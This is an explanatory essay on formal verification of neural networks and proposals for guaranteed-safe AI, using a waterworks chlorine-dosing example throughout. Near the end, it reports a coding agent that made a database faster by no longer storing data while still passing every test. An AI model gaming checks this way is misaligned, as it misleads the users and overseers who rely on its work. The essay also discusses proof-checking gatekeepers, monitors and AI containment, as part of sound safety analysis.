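Engineers can already prove things about trained neural networks, but only narrow properties of fairly small ones. A shield avoids the need for such proofs by limiting what a network's output can do. But when no simple device can replace the network's judgement, such as when a car has to recognise a pedestrian, people need to know something about the network itself.

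*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest for verification tools. Each task consists of a fixed network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool must prove that every input in the range gives an output that meets the condition, or find an input that doesn't. A proof covers only the weights the network had when it was verified, so a system that keeps learning needs a new proof after each update, or a limit on what updates can change.

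### Bounds on a very small network

Many networks consist mainly of weighted sums and rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network at the waterworks receives an estimate, x, of how much chlorine the water loses on its way to customers. The estimate lies between 0 and 2 milligrams per litre, and the network has two ReLUs:

- h₁ = ReLU(x − 1)
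- h₂ = ReLU(1 − x)
- dose = 3 + h₁ + h₂

We want to prove that the dose never exceeds 4. The simplest method is to work out the lowest and highest value at each stage. Since x is between 0 and 2, both x − 1 and 1 − x are between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1 and the dose is between 3 and 5. That range is correct but too wide to prove the limit, because the method bounds each ReLU separately, and the two can't both output 1 for the same x.

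A better method keeps track of x. Over this range, h₁ is never more than x/2, and h₂ is never more than 1 − x/2. These limits add up to 1, so the dose never exceeds 4.

In larger networks, straight-line limits like these still leave gaps. The tool can then split the problem into cases. In our example, the cases would be x below 1, where h₁ is 0, and x above 1, where h₂ is 0. Each case is easier to bound than the whole range, and the tool keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, combines straight-line limits with this kind of splitting, according to Ladner and colleagues.

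### Why exact verification is hard

It is decidable whether a ReLU network meets a condition of this kind. Each ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs 0. Once a tool fixes which ReLUs are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks the condition. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so trying them all always gives an answer, but with 300 ReLUs there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns to try.

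In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of NP. Here "yes" means that the network breaks its condition, and the pattern of ReLUs can serve as the certificate. A 3-SAT puzzle can be turned into a network as follows:

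1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. An input of 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. For a condition such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", calculate a + (1 − b) + c and cap the result at 1. A ReLU can do this, because the smaller of 1 and s is 1 − ReLU(1 − s).
3. Calculate how far each input is from ½, which two more ReLUs can do. The distance reaches ½ only if the input is exactly 0 or 1.
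4. Add up all these results. The total reaches its maximum, 1 for every condition plus ½ for every variable, only if the inputs are all 0 or 1 and satisfy the whole puzzle.

A tool that could always quickly tell whether the total stays below this maximum could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

This result makes a network's safety harder to establish than its danger, as with halting. One bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, while a proof of safety may have to cover a vast number of cases. The result doesn't prove that verification takes exponential time, because nobody knows whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions, and the algorithms of October 2026 already solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. It also concerns the worst networks, which may be very different from trained ones.

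### What the tools attempt

The contest includes networks of very different sizes. These are some of the tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone settles down from any state in a given region |
| Two image classifiers called vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A picture keeps its label if its colour values each change by up to 1/255 |
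| Predictors of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | The prediction stays stable when 2 to 16 inputs are off by 5% to 40% |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000–680,000 | The plan breaks the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label after small changes to between 1 and 150,528 values |

The table shows what the tools attempt, and a tool may run out of time on any task. The largest openly available language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. One of the contest's few language tasks uses a sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

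Even a successful proof can cover very little. If a tool proves that one picture keeps its label after small changes, the proof doesn't apply to any other picture. For a language model, even stating the property to be proved is hard, because nobody can describe "never helps anyone poison the water" as a range of numbers.

Making a network easier to verify may make it less useful. The two vision transformers were built with only two or three layers so that tools might be able to verify them, and they are right on only about 60% of ordinary test pictures.

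Rounding can also make a proved limit fail, because many tools' proofs assume exact arithmetic while a real network rounds its results. A dose with a proved limit of 4 might come out as 4.00001. Earlier contests allowed counterexamples to break the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and the judges could count both answers as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to stay exactly within the stated range, but Ladner and colleagues accept that rounding can still change the verdict in borderline cases. At the waterworks, engineers could lower the constant in the dose formula from 3 to 2.99, prove that the dose never exceeds 3.99, and show separately that rounding adds less than 0.01.

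### Guarantees that last beyond one step

A proof about a single step can sometimes guarantee something about every later step. For example, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the system's state that keeps falling until the system settles.

Suppose a controller halves the difference between a tank's level and its 5-litre target at each step. The size of that difference never increases, so it can serve as a Lyapunov function. A tank that starts within 4 litres of the target will stay within 4 litres of it forever, and to prove this we only have to check one step from each level between 1 and 9 litres.

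For a more complicated system, a second network can learn the function, and a verification tool can check that the function's value falls at each step. The drone task works roughly like this, but its controller is tiny, and the drone is replaced by a small network trained to imitate its movements. The proof therefore applies to the imitation, and whether a real drone would settle down depends on how good the imitation is.

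### Three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework for guaranteed safe AI consists of a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. In the drone task, the imitation drone is the world model, settling down is the specification, and α,β-CROWN could be the verifier.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in 2023 to rely on systems that are proven safe, including the hardware that AI runs on. In an online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answers the objection from the halting problem much as CSER does, by arguing that engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. Like CSER's advice, this is harder to apply to a network whose weights come from training.

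Tegmark suggests replacing the network with ordinary code that can be proved correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool analysed the network and wrote code to do the same task, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. People could run the code instead of the network, so the network's size would no longer matter. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The approach helps only when reasonably simple code can do the job, and nobody has written simple code that recognises pedestrians as well as a network does.

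Tegmark also argues that it should be illegal to build a general AI without at least a quantitative limit on its risk, just as companies can't sell a drug without one. This would put the burden of proof on developers, as Yampolskiy also wants. Unlike Yampolskiy, Tegmark expects that developers could sometimes meet it.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme called Safeguarded AI to put these ideas into practice. Its original director was David Dalrymple, the framework's first author. The first plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in important industries. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs.

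The plan has changed substantially since then. In November 2025, ARIA published an interview about the decision to drop a dedicated machine-learning team (ARIA, 2025). The programme's leaders had come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon provide many of the abilities the team was meant to develop, and they would probably have rejected every applicant anyway.

In May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, set out the current plan in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA has moved the £18 million for machine learning to software tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. It has also stopped counting on an international agreement about gatekeepers and now aims to make society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

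ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million between them, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The programme has therefore shifted from proving that advanced AI is safe to using AI to prove that other systems are secure. This goal is more achievable, and secure software would make it harder for a superintelligence to break into a waterworks. But it would provide little protection if people had put the superintelligence in charge of the waterworks.

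Ammann still hopes to work on physical systems later, and lists water treatment as a possible application. One design combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about how all three behave together. The monitor would also compare new measurements with the world model to detect when the model no longer fits. For neural controllers, such as one that keeps a power grid stable, Ammann hopes to use learned certificates like the drone's, since a direct proof may be infeasible.

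### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs can deliver far less than the proponents of these plans promise. His main objection is that a proof is about symbols, so it can't by itself rule out harm in the world.

The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with the help of formally verified software. The proof covered bugs in the code but not problems with the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

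Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, he says, we would have to simulate years of its effects on the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of activity in one very simple cell. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and we don't have the measurements we would need to start simulating a body.

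This is a strong objection to a proof that a sequence is harmless, but a narrower proof may still be useful. One reader replied that supporters mean something more modest, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine needs a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to compare sequences against it, but it doesn't need to simulate a human. The guarantee wouldn't cover pathogens missing from the list, including any that a superintelligence had just invented.

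A world model doesn't always have to be detailed. The tank's shield relies only on an upper limit to the flow, which engineers can measure. Omohundro also points out that physicists already know the basic laws behind everyday events. Another participant in the discussion replied that nobody has derived how water freezes from those laws without help from experiments. Engineers would mostly have to rely on simpler, tested models, and a superintelligence might act in conditions where nobody has tested them.

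It may be even harder to specify that a system causes no harm elsewhere. Another participant accepts that a program could come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But suppose the program also uses the internet, and a series of normal requests triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need to describe every system the program might affect and everything that could go wrong there.

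Dickson's last objection applies even if the proof is perfect. Someone who receives a DNA synthesiser and a proof about its design can't easily tell whether the machine matches the design. The user of an online chatbot can't tell which program is sending the replies. Ammann accepts that this problem is unsolved and suggests adapting methods from cryptography and supply-chain security. Inspectors would probably still have to open some of the machines.

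Omohundro says he aims to protect infrastructure from attack by AI, including by limiting the computing power an AI can use. One reader calls this a useful supplement to alignment but warns that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure. *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise welcomes AI-written verified software but does not treat it as a substitute for AI safety work.

### What changed when AI began writing proofs

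Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems, but not to help much with modelling and specification until superintelligence arrived. In reply, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. Their forecast for proofs was, if anything, too cautious.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. Xena reports that about 45% of them came with code for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

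AI has also made it much cheaper to prove things about software. Lean (2026), a presentation about the proof checker, describes a project to verify part of the programming language Move. It took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without. Larger projects followed in the autumn:

- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. It also found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the size of the proofs.
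- Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, describe more than 3 million lines of proof about the messaging app Signal. They cover its main cryptographic protections down to the instructions that the processor carries out.

This progress mainly helps the verifier, one of the three parts of guaranteed safe AI. Verification works so well for software partly because the other two parts, the world model and the specification, are easier there. Processors follow published rules, so the world model can be very accurate, and many programs can share a specification such as "never read memory that belongs to another program".

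Specifications still go wrong, even in mathematics. Xena notes that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily be misled.

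Some statements are also too long to check easily. An AI proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most complicated ones. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a mistake in them would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. A working proof is less reassuring for safety, because a specification that leaves out a danger is usually easier to prove.

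Software specifications have similar problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) checked a collection of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications and found that 80 specifications were arguably wrong, although the people who assembled the collection had accepted all of them.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that specifications and models are now the main constraint because proofs have become easier to produce. They add that AI can help by finding bugs, because writing a formal description forces people and AI models to state their assumptions. At a waterworks, an AI might notice that two engineers had assumed different flow rates, but it could not discover from their documents that a pipe had corroded.

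*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the new version still passed every test. A proof would have prevented this if the specification had required the database to return what users had saved, but not if it had covered only speed.

He also describes a compression program with a proof that users always get back exactly the data they put in. This specification guards against lost data, but a program that copied its input without compressing it would also meet the specification.

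### A correct proof about the wrong quantity

A complete proof can still fail to rule out a harm. For example, we proved that the network with two ReLUs never adds more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Suppose the specification requires exactly that, because the engineers were worried about poisoning people with chlorine.

Suppose an outlying village gets its water from the same works, but the water takes five days to arrive and loses half its chlorine each day. Even at the highest dose, the water contains only 4 ÷ 32 = 0.125 milligrams of chlorine per litre when it reaches the village. If the water needs at least 0.2 milligrams per litre to keep germs from growing, people there could fall ill even though the network never breaks its specification.

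A more thorough proof wouldn't help, because the specification limits the chlorine leaving the works, while the villagers' health depends on the chlorine at their taps. This gap would remain even if engineers correctly extended the proof to the rounding errors, the processor's instructions and the pump, and a monitor found that the actual doses matched the predicted ones.

Suppose the engineers change the specification to require between 0.2 and 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre at every tap. The world model must then include how long the water spends in the pipes and how quickly the chlorine disappears. A verifier can then prove that no dose at the works meets the specification at every tap. Chlorine falls by a factor of 32 before the water reaches the village, so the water would have to start with 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 milligrams per litre, which is over the limit for people who live next to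 the works.

The engineers could add more chlorine near the village, or flush the pipe so that the water arrives in four days. If they flushed the pipe, any dose from 3.2 to 4 would be enough, and they would have to adjust the network, which sometimes adds only 3. An AI could work this out in moments once somebody had asked about the taps. Its answer would still depend on measurements of the pipes, which the engineers would need to repeat in summer because chlorine disappears faster in warm water.
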